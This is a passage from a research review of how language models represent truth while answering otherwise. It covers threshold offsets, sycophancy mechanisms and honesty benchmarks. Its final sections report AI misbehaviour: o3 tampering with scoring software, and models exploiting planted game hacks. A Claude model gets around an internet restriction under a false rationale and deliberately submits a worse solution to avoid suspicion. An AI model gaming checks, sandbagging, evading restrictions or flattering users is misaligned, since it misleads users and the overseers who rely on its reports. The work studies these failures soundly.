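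Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9 per cent, but the order of the items by margin stayed largely the same. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2 per cent. No threshold on the original margins could achieve that, so the extra text probably added computation.

The researchers then varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew (Spearman rank correlation −0.93), while the AUC of the margin changed much less. A prompt that seems to make a model worse at logic may therefore have shifted only its threshold.

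### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a network's answers carry no information about the truth, the AUCs of the probe and the margin together indicate what has gone wrong. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a different threshold |
| Concealment | high | near 0.5 | access to the activations |
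| Absence | low | low | nothing that reads the existing activations |

In concealment, the truth direction is at right angles to the difference between the two answer words' stored vectors. Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, with a little concealment, since the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's. This AUC gap was 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

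In a second task, the model had to say whether an ant ends at a given position after a list of moves on a grid. The wrong positions were correct for other lists, so the position alone didn't reveal the right answer. The small model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was hardly any information about the right answer to recover. With two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704. The probe's failure where the model couldn't do the task matters because a probe that succeeded everywhere would probably be computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the model.

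Some errors fit none of the three regimes. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 for one order of the options. This means it ranked the items almost perfectly backwards, which no choice of threshold can correct. The same model was right 93 per cent of the time when the options were YES and NO.

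Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, found a similar offset in newer models, using logic problems whose answer is true, false or unknown. Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems. The researchers added a constant to each answer's score, chosen so that the model gave the three answers equally often on a separate set of problems. In one case, the scores for false, true and unknown were −6.18, −5.89 and −3.49. Adding 1.55, 3.25 and 0 changed them to −4.63, −2.64 and −3.49, giving the correct answer, true, the highest score.

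This raised accuracy from 33.3 to 60.2 per cent. Shuffling the corrected answers among the problems would give about a third right, so the gain didn't come only from using each word equally often. But a probe on the same problems reached 83.0 per cent, so constant shifts closed only a little over half of the gap between the model's original answers and the probe's. Yan and colleagues describe many such failures as "merely expression failures", which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Some of the loss varies from problem to problem, and in Pythia, an older family of models, the correction produced no reliable gain.

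An activation can also carry information that has little bearing on the answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted a wrong intermediate result in multi-step arithmetic problems and let models of 3 to 8 billion parameters continue. Linear probes distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with AUCs above 0.98, but their scores hardly predicted which corrupted problems would end in a wrong final answer. If the probes give every corrupted problem a high score, the scores can't show which ones the model will recover from. Recovery must therefore depend on something other than the signal the probes detect.

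### When the visible text explains the probe's success

All this assumes that the probe detects something that isn't already visible in the model's output. Researchers can check this with one-word answers, but the quality of free text can show in the text itself. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions, probes seemed to predict which ones were correct. A baseline using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, did as well or better. For the 4-billion-parameter model, with correctness judged by two large language models, the baseline had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could detect without a probe.

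Poor labels can also inflate a probe's score. If a researcher counts an answer as correct because it shares keywords with the reference answer, the probe can score well by detecting those keywords. Villuri and colleagues found that such an artefact persisted when they tested the probe on new structures. Their results show that a high probe score during free writing is insufficient evidence of hidden knowledge, though the activations may still be informative.

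*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports on probes trained to detect whether a request requires an AI assistant to get outside information, calculate something, or take an action that changes something, such as making a booking. The probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of requests, depending on the model, while the models' own written labels did so for only 54 to 69 per cent. But classifiers that used only the wording of the request reached 83 to 86 per cent, and the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models got a description of the categories and four examples. Much of the gap between the probes and the models' labels could therefore come from the models' unfamiliarity with the categories. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes kept a lead of about 20 points over the text classifiers, so they were using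 more than the wording.

Even a probe that beats every text baseline may be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. If so, a probe could fail to distinguish a falsehood the model had learned well from a fact.

### What a faulty threshold says about motivation

A fourth toy network, D, has the score t + 5, where t again stands for truth. D answers yes to everything, as Qwen3-0.6B did. Deleting t changes D's margin by 1 but doesn't change any of its answers, so D seems not to use truth if we look only at its answers.

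But D differs from network A, whose score of t + 3u put the user's approval first. Subtracting 5 from D's score makes all its answers correct. No constant can do that for A, because A scores a false statement that the user likes at 2 and a true statement that the user dislikes at −2. The constant in D doesn't depend on the facts or the user, so it isn't a rival motive. Checking whether a constant corrects the answers is therefore a good first test of whether an error reflects a preference, provided the items include conflict cases.

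An offset is not a wish to deceive either, because a deceiver's answers have to depend on the facts, as those of network B did with its score of −t. Qwen3-0.6B gave the same answer to valid and invalid conclusions, and half of its answers were true. The 4-billion-parameter model looks more like network B on the letter-labelled version of the task, where its margins were reversed. But it answered correctly with YES and NO, and a model that aimed to mislead would have no reason to do so only when the labels were "A" and "B". Villuri and colleagues attribute the reversal to the model failing to connect its verdict to arbitrary symbols.

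Villuri and colleagues found an offset of 2.6 in the version of Qwen3-0.6B from before its instruction training, so preference training that rewarded agreement does not fully explain why the model says YES. Later training may have enlarged the offset, but the comparison is uncertain because the two versions need different prompt formats.

None of this shows that these networks are motivated by truth, because nothing in the YES/NO experiment set truth against a rival.

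Other errors come closer to real indifference. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only to predict Classical Chinese text. Its perplexity, which is higher for text the model gives a lower probability, was on average 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. But the model used phrases of doubt less often in its responses to unfamiliar questions (3.5 per cent) than to familiar ones (8.3 per cent). The researchers attribute this to the classical texts, in which officials often profess ignorance out of politeness before giving a detailed answer. The difference between the two rates is only suggestive, since it comes from seven snapshots of one training run. Still, it shows how training on prediction can leave a network's phrases of doubt unconnected to the probabilities it assigns, a problem that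 changing a threshold on YES and NO would not fix.

### How far the result carries

The evidence for a faulty threshold comes from small open models, mostly on artificial logic problems in English with a fixed set of answers. Villuri and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. They moved the threshold only after the model had run, whereas inference-time intervention changes the activations during the run. Their measurements therefore give good support to their account of where the right answer fails to reach the output, but they did not test that account causally inside the network.

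Larger models may also have the problem. In the YES/NO task, the offset was gone in models with 4 billion parameters, and Villuri and colleagues regard it as a property of small models. But in Yan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" almost every time. The two set-ups differ in the number of answers and in how the researchers scored them, and either difference could matter as much as model size.

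Qwen3-8B was less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter version when it could write freely (84.8 per cent against 93.2), largely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Choosing between the two words by their logits raised its accuracy to 94.3 per cent. This method doesn't work for an ordinary paragraph, which results from hundreds of token choices and so has no single logit margin to correct.

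## Sycophancy and indifference to truth

A sycophantic model's answer depends on what the user thinks, unlike that of a model that says YES to everyone. Seeking the user's approval can therefore conflict with answering truthfully. Researchers can study this conflict by asking a question with and without a wrong opinion from the user, then comparing what happens inside the network.

In answer sycophancy, the user names a wrong answer and the model adopts it. A model can also abandon a correct answer when the user only asks "Are you sure?" Opinion sycophancy occurs on questions that may have no right answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) defines it as a shift from a neutral position to endorsing the user's opinion as the model's own.

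How often models agree with a user's wrong answer depends on which questions are counted. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven open models of similar size multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and added a randomly chosen wrong answer as the user's belief. The models agreed with it 63.7 per cent of the time on average, but that figure includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, kept only science questions that a model still answered correctly when the options were reordered. On 32.8 per cent of these, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct switched to at least one of the three wrong answers when the user endorsed it.

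### One question, asked twice

The correct answer to one of these questions is (D), helium. The model answers D when the user gives no opinion, but answers B, hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)".

Researchers can use the logit lens to see where each answer forms. It computes logits from an intermediate layer's activation as if that layer were the last. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues found that neither answer is clearly ahead in the first ten layers. Runs with and without the user's opinion in the prompt separate between layers 16 and 19. The right answer gains in the run without the opinion, while the user's answer gains in the run with it and dominates from about layer 19.

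In the run with the opinion, the right answer never builds up a strong lead, so the logit lens doesn't show the network first favoring the right answer and then switching away from it. Wang and colleagues call the process an override of learned knowledge, but they also observe that the opinion keeps the factual preference from emerging, which is a different process.

They then patched activations in both directions. Copying the plain run's activation into the opinion run lowered Llama's sycophancy by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap raised it to 47 per cent on plain questions. However, they made the swap at layer 32, the last one, where the network has little left to do except compare the activation with its vocabulary. The swap therefore mostly transfers a finished answer. It shows that the late activation determines the output, but not how the opinion affected that activation.

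Chen and colleagues patched every layer in turn, at the final position in the text, where the answer forms. They measured how far each swap restored the original answer:

restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Here Δ is the logit margin between the right answer and the user's answer. If the margin is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the opinion run and 1 after patching, then patching has restored (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or half, of the difference.

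Relabelling the options so that helium is B would change the output from D to B, just as a user's opinion does, so Chen and colleagues included a relabelled version without any opinion as a control. Patching the plain run into the relabelled run has almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on, so that is where the network retrieves its answer. Patching the plain run into the opinion run starts to restore the right answer at about layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the final position several layers before the network retrieves an answer, and it biases the retrieval.

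### The heads that carry an opinion

The attention step in each layer consists of several units called heads, which work in parallel and each select information from other positions. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Chen and colleagues patched them one at a time and found a few early heads that matter only when the user has stated an opinion. They had selected questions on which the model gave way, so sycophancy started at 100 per cent. Patching the four strongest heads together reduced it to 13.5 per cent. Switching off a single early head raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the user stated an opinion and lowered it by at most 6 points on plain questions. In the Mistral and Gemma models they tested, the opinion was spread over more heads.

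These heads seem to carry a pointer to the option the user prefers, which later layers have to use to look up the option itself. When the researchers copied an early head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one, the first question's wrong answer became only slightly more probable. Copying the output of a late head, which carries the answer itself, had about five times the effect. The early heads don't depend on the user repeating the option's label or wording. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars".

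"Are you sure?" works differently because it doesn't contain an answer. Only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as before. Several of the heads specific to this kind of doubt strongly encoded the original, correct answer after the user had objected, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. But the model had already written the correct answer, so the heads may encode what it said earlier, whether or not it was true. That would be a simpler explanation than the network encoding the truth while giving it up.

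In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this kind of reversal by steering. They trained probes to distinguish conversations in which a model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept the answer, then pushed activations away from the sycophantic side. The table shows the percentage of correct first answers that each model abandoned.

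| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, whole activation | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction, selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

A probe on Gemma's whole activation detected sycophancy with 99.6 per cent accuracy, but steering along the probe's direction did not reduce sycophancy. Steering a small set of middle-layer heads worked better in both Gemma and Llama, although steering in a random direction also helped Llama somewhat. The benefit was smaller on other question sets. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma's sycophancy rate fell only from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent.

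Some of the steered replies still sound deferential. When a user asked whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, and then challenged the answer, the steered Gemma apologised and told the user they were right to question it. It then repeated its correct answer, humans.

Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a direction that earlier research had linked to truthful answers. Its first and second answers both became more accurate, but it abandoned correct answers as often as before. What helps this model find the right answer therefore seems largely separate from what makes it keep that answer when a user objects. If giving way were a simple contest between truth and approval, steering the model toward truth should have made it give way less often.

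### One tendency or several

A motive to please should show up in more than one kind of conversation. Baez and colleagues tested whether models represent giving in on facts the same way they represent giving in on opinions, by training a probe on one kind of conversation and trying it on the other.

In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual cases detected opinion sycophancy with an AUC of 0.91, almost as high as the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinion cases. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the factual probe reached only 0.61, compared with 0.92 for the opinion probe. The steering vectors for the two kinds of sycophancy were also similar in Gemma but not in Llama, with cosine similarities of 0.84 and −0.11 respectively, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Gemma therefore seems to have one tendency to agree that covers both facts and opinions, while Llama seems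 to have two that barely overlap.

When the researchers tried to remove sycophancy from Llama using a single vector for both kinds, they could lower the rate of opinion sycophancy only to 14 per cent without spoiling the model's replies. With a separate vector for each kind, they could lower it to 7 per cent. However, the probes read the activation at the end of a finished reply, so they may partly detect how a concession is worded. The two sets of conversations may also differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy.

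Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) draw a finer division in *Gotta Catch them all*. They gave Gemma-2 personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier that saw only the replies identified the persona 57.8 per cent of the time, while probes on the activations separated the personas perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer examined. However, the persona's description was in the prompt, so the probes could have picked it up from there. Without personas, in situations designed to create each kind of pressure, probes still reached 96.7 per cent, but they may have been recognising the situation.

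Jain and colleagues also found that adding the approval-seeking persona's directions to a neutral run reproduced nearly all of the persona's effect. Removing each persona's directions from a run that had them changed the output by less than 7 per cent. The model can respond to these directions without depending on them, presumably because it holds the same information elsewhere. The three types of agreement are therefore clearly encoded, but it's doubtful that they work as three separate motives.

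### Agreement that builds up during reasoning

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives a user's opinion more time to influence the answer. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences where four such models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, committed to a user's wrong answer. He used questions each model got right more than half the time when nobody suggested an answer.

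To measure a sentence's effect, Duszenko had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The sentence's importance is the share of correct final answers in the first set minus the share in the second. If 16 of the 20 completions from before the sentence are correct and 4 of the 20 from after it are correct, its importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. He calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5.

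In one conversation, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks which events occur at tectonic plate boundaries and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentions the village and begins to favour the user's suggestion. The log ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's suggestion falls from 5.4 to −2.4.

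In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model Duszenko examined most closely, a strong anchor of either kind appeared in 87 per cent of sycophantic responses but only 13 per cent of correct ones. Sycophantic anchors mostly came 5 to 15 per cent of the way through the reasoning.

Across the four models, probes predicted sycophancy with 55 to 68 per cent accuracy at the end of the prompt and 73 to 78 per cent at the anchor, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. The increase supports the first claim, but accuracy at the end of the prompt was at least 63 per cent for three of the models, so some of the tendency was detectable before they had written anything. Much of it could also be predicted from the written reasoning. Activations predicted anchors much better than the words did only in the Llama-based model (91.9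 against 76.7 per cent), and the words did better in the Falcon model.

### Overridden or revised

When a model agrees with a user who wrongly says the answer is hydrogen, the network may still encode helium as the right answer while something else determines the output. Or the user's claim may have caused the network to encode hydrogen as the right answer instead. Only the first is a clear case of representing the truth without being motivated by it. In the second, the user has misled the network, and its answer matches the information it now has.

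The experiments so far don't settle which of these happens. Duszenko's tsunami example looks like a change of verdict, but he tracked the answer the model was about to give, which would also change if approval were outweighing truth. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the late heads encode the right answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run, but the probes read only what these heads write at the final position. The network retrieves its answer from the position of the correct option in the plain run and from the position of the user's option in the opinion run. The activation at "helium" might still mark it as correct, in which case the network would encode the truth without retrieving it.

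The model may also be right to be influenced, because a user's statement is evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives its own a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. A user who is right 75 per cent of the time disagrees, which is evidence of 3 to 1 against the model's answer. If the two judgements are independent, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and the model should keep its answer but with less confidence. If the user is right 95 per cent of the time, the evidence against the answer is 19 to 1, and the model should switch. In this simple case, the model should defer only if the user's reliability exceeds its confidence in its own answer.

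If models treated opinions as evidence, they would defer more to experts. But when Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, each model's rate of agreement varied by no more than 4.4 per cent. Changing "they believe" to "I believe" had a larger effect, raising agreement by 13.6 per cent on average, although an expert's belief is about equally good evidence either way.

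Duszenko's set-up supports the same conclusion. He reports that merely suggesting a wrong answer doesn't reliably sway his models, so he had users first talk about their uncertainty or their personal stake in the subject. A user's uncertainty should make the suggestion less credible.

These results suggest that the models don't weigh evidence carefully, but a model can weigh evidence badly without trying to please. Wang and colleagues argue that their models ignore expertise because they don't encode it, since the average activations for the three levels of expertise are nearly parallel. (A probe might still be able to tell the levels apart, even with similar averages.) A model that doesn't encode who is speaking might treat every confident claim as moderately good evidence.

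To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the evidence and the user's wishes independently. In one version, the user says that a reliable textbook gives B as the answer but that they were hoping for D. In another, the user says that they picked B at random and hope it is right. A model that treats claims as evidence should move towards B only in the first version, while one that seeks approval should do so only in the second.

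The experimenter would also need to measure the network's verdict on each option while this happens, using a truth probe trained on plain statements. If the probe still classifies hydrogen as false while the model answers hydrogen, the network has answered against its own verdict. If the probe now classifies hydrogen as true, the user's claim has changed the verdict. Harding's test for misrepresentation would then provide a causal check, because restoring the verdict from the plain run should bring back the right answer only if the verdict had changed. The probe would also need checking, because it might respond to what the user has just asserted instead of what the network computes to be true.

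### What preference training changes

Some of the mechanism for agreeing with users forms before preference training. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had only pretraining. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both versions. This makes sense because pretraining teaches a network to predict text, and a document that has just stated an answer will probably repeat it.

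The later stages of training more than doubled the influence of the user's opinion through these heads and left the retrieval of facts intact. In the instruction-tuned model, the ten strongest heads had an average effect of 0.116 on the restoration scale, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The heads that retrieve answers barely changed (0.118 and 0.117). The comparison covers all the later stages together, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

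*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests preference training more directly. It uses a simulated marketplace in which an AI assistant helps a customer choose a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves this unknown. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

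| The assistant's information | Before (per cent) | After (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Feature unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Customers liked this. The share of replies with a perfect rating rose by 48 per cent, to over 80 per cent of all replies.

To find out whether the model had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its beliefs. They estimated a belief p by putting the statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and taking the probability it gave to the statement being true. The claim y is 1 if the model tells the customer that the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

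BI = 1 − |r|, with r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] · √(q(1 − q))

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs behind the "true" and "false" claims, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and q is the share of "true" claims. The number r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they hardly depend on them.

Suppose four speakers each hold beliefs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 about four statements:

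| Speaker | Claims, in order | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | true, true, false, false | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lying | false, false, true, true | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent | true, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |
| Lenient | true, true, true, false | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The sincere speaker and the liar get the same index because what each one says depends on what they believe, and they differ only in the sign of r.

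After the training, the index rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still largely tracked the truth but became "uncommitted to reporting it". If so, the training left the model's representation of the truth mostly intact but made the model less motivated by it.

The lenient speaker in the table ranks the four statements correctly and just has a low threshold for calling something true, yet its index is 0.22 higher than the sincere speaker's. A shift in threshold could therefore account for part of the rise. In the marketplace, the customer always wants the product to have the feature, so a general bias towards "yes" and a tendency to say what the customer hopes for produce the same claims. Telling them apart would require customers who hope for a "no", such as someone who wants a phone without a camera.

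The measure of belief is also limited because it comes from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, not its activations, and the training could have affected those answers too. The index can't detect misleading statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns while omitting its risks. Liang and colleagues call this paltering and found that it became 57.8 per cent more frequent in the marketplace and that the damage it did to customers' choices nearly doubled.

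### Lying and indifference

Liang and colleagues take their central idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished lying from indifference to truth. Unlike a liar, someone indifferent to the truth doesn't need to know it. They say whatever makes the right impression, which may happen to be true.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that preference training produces indifference to truth by design. Raters reward answers that sound helpful and confident and penalise "I don't know", so a model learns to sound as if it knows, without any intention to deceive. The argument is plausible, but DeVilling goes too far in claiming that the reward leaves out truth altogether. Raters often notice errors and mark them down, so they reward truth when they can check it. A model trained this way may learn to care about accuracy when answers are easy to check and about making a good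 impression when they are not.

A sycophantic model's answers depend on the user's opinion, so they are true whenever the user is right. If users are right 90 per cent of the time, a toy network that always agrees with them would show a correlation of 0.8 between its claims and the truth. A low score for indifference to truth is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless the test includes many cases in which the user is wrong.

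The MASK benchmark, released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, directly compares a model's statements with its beliefs. It first checks that the model has a stable belief about a fact by putting neutral questions to it more than once. It then pressures the model to say something else, for example by making it the spokesman for a company with something to hide. A statement that contradicts the stable belief counts as a lie, whether or not the statement is true, so a model that sincerely reports a mistaken belief is honest but inaccurate. In the first results, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these results don't establish how honest the systems of 2026 are.

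MASK defines lying more broadly than Frankfurt does. Its definition includes a model that says something false because its role requires it and would have said something true in another role. MASK also measures the model's belief outside the situation in which the model speaks, so it can't rule out that pressure in that situation changed the belief. However, being given a spokesman's role is less of a reason for a model to change its belief than hearing a user claim to know the answer.

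Evidence from inside the network is no clearer. Chen and colleagues discuss a 2026 study in which Pandey found attention heads common to sycophancy and lying, which would suggest that a sycophantic model represents its answer as false. But Pandey found these heads by comparing correct with incorrect opinions, and Chen and colleagues think these heads probably respond to truth in general.

One can also tell lying from indifference by changing the facts while keeping everything else the same. A liar would make a claim more often when it was false, and an indifferent speaker would make it equally often either way. In the marketplace experiment, training made the assistant much less responsive to the facts, but it still claimed the feature more often when the product had it (97.8 per cent) than when it didn't (67.9 per cent).

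## Acting against a user's intent while representing it

A coding assistant asked to make a program faster might instead tamper with the timer. This fails the user even if the assistant openly describes what it did. Researchers call such behavior reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's author did not intend. A model that does this may have misunderstood the task, or it may have represented the user's intent without being motivated by it.

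### How o3 gamed its scores

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes several such cases. METR, which tests how well AI models can work on their own, had given the models tasks in software development and AI research. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and stopped that software from measuring the real running time. In another task, o3 altered the scoring software so that any answer would get a perfect score.

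The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the rate was about 30 per cent, and on one problem o3 reward hacked in every run. METR suggests this may be because RE-Bench lets the model read the whole scoring program, though the tasks may also be harder. People who attempted the tasks were paid for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

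To find out whether o3 had misunderstood the user's intention, METR showed the model one of its own plans and asked whether the plan followed that intention. The model answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its hack was what the user intended, so not every hack went against the intention as o3 understood it.

METR then added instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

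| Added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned a hack, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With 20 runs and a true rate of 80 per cent, chance alone typically moves a count by about two. The table therefore can't show whether any instruction helped a little or made things worse, but none came close to stopping the hacks. METR concedes that o3 could probably tell that the research story was contrived.

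Newer models do this too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings and found that all of them exploited flaws in how the tasks were specified, Grok 4 most often. Rogero lists further cases from 2026, including one in July in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on a test. He finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often.

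### Planting hacks that a program can detect

METR had to look for hacks by flagging suspicious runs and then reading them, and it probably missed some. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted the hacks themselves. They gave models text games such as Wordle, together with a simulated file system. It might contain a file with the solution, or the game's source code with a bug that a player could exploit. For each planted hack, the researchers defined a function

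h(observation, action) = 1 if the action exploits the hack, and 0 otherwise

so a program can count hacks without anyone having to judge them. The hack rate is the share of runs, each several games long, in which at least one action scored 1.

Across 21 games and 12 models, the average hacking rate was 17.2 per cent, ranging from 8.5 for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 for Grok 4.1 Fast. These rates are weak evidence about intent, because the prompts did not forbid the models to read other files. In a separate experiment with five models, the researchers compared prompts that only gave the rules with prompts that explicitly forbade hacking. Forbidding it lowered the rate in every model, but some hacking remained. The remaining hacking is the clearest evidence of acting against intent, because part of the drop could have come from the prompt clarifying what the user wanted.

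Roth and colleagues argue that the hacks are deliberate, partly because in the written reasoning they examined, models acknowledge the rules before breaking them and explicitly dismiss legitimate alternatives. This is good evidence that the hacks in those runs were deliberate, but a selection of transcripts doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

The other argument relies on repetition. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games, and once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again. This makes an accident unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model represented the hack as forbidden, because a model that considered the solution file fair to use would also go back to it. Roth and colleagues also call hacking "addictive", but the repetition doesn't show that one hack leads to another. If a model never opened the file in half its runs and opened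 it in every game of the other half, it would hack in 50 per cent of all games and in 100 per cent of games after an earlier hack, even if hacking once had no effect on what it did next. They concede that a model may open files out of curiosity and that a weak one may trigger a bug by accident.

### What models say afterwards and write at the time

o3's ten "no" answers came after it had written the plan. To answer, it only had to recognise that the plan in front of it conflicted with the user's wishes. Gekhman and colleagues found that a network can recognise a right answer that it almost never produces, and o3 might similarly recognise a bad plan without having represented the problem while writing it. The ten answers also concern a single plan, so they show that o3's verdict was stable but not how often it would give the same verdict about other hacks.

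The reasoning a model writes before it acts is evidence of what it represented at the time. METR built a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on o3's hidden reasoning for 2,752 of METR's earlier queries. METR read the flagged passages and confirmed that they discussed reward hacking, in much the same terms as o3's final outputs.

Attempts to conceal a hack are stronger evidence that a model recognises it is acting against the user's intent, because a model that thought its conduct was permitted would have no reason to hide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case that Anthropic documented in its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

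Visible reasoning can also mislead in either direction. In a benchmark by Thaman, quoted by Rogero, 72 per cent of hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present their exploits as legitimate problem-solving, so a model that writes about a hack may not recognise it as one. A model may also hack without writing anything about it. On tests designed to reveal whether a model is trying to please its grader, Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 saved during training reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. Their final actions were aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so in at least 7 per cent they acted this way without mentioning the grader.

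### What activations show during off-limits actions

Activations can reveal something that a model doesn't write down at the time or admit afterwards. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) came out in April 2026. It used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation down into features, which are directions that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Features associated with unsafe or rule-breaking behaviour were often active while early versions of the model took overly aggressive or destructive actions.

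In one training episode, the task involved deleting files, but a bug had left the model without the tool to delete them. The model emptied the files instead. While it was considering this, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic describes the solution as valid and the restriction as only implied, so the case shows that such features track the user's intent only loosely.

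Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports a much wider search. The researchers trained probes for concerns such as dishonesty and reward hacking and ran them on every transcript during most of the model's later training. A pipeline based on Claude grouped and filtered the transcripts with the highest scores, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. (Anthropic did not use the probe scores directly as a training signal.)

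A second Claude-based system then examined the concerning transcripts for mismatches between the model's internal states and its stated reasoning. Its main tool was a natural language autoencoder, part of which translates an activation into a short description in ordinary words. Three of the cases bear on intent:

- The model's instructions forbade direct internet access. It tried to get around the restriction, and its visible reasoning presented this as a check of whether the network was working. The descriptions of its activations called the step a deliberate way past the filter.
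- A user asked about an image that was missing from the conversation. The model described it in detail, while the readings repeatedly described the content as made up.
- A coding task's finished solution was available in the project's history, and nothing forbade looking at it. The model used it and justified its choice as ordinary engineering. According to one reading, the reasoning had to look like good practice and not just like matching the grader.

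Anthropic cautions that the tool's descriptions can contain made-up content. They are evidence that the model encodes an association between its situation and certain concepts, but they don't on their own establish that it uses those concepts in its reasoning or actions.

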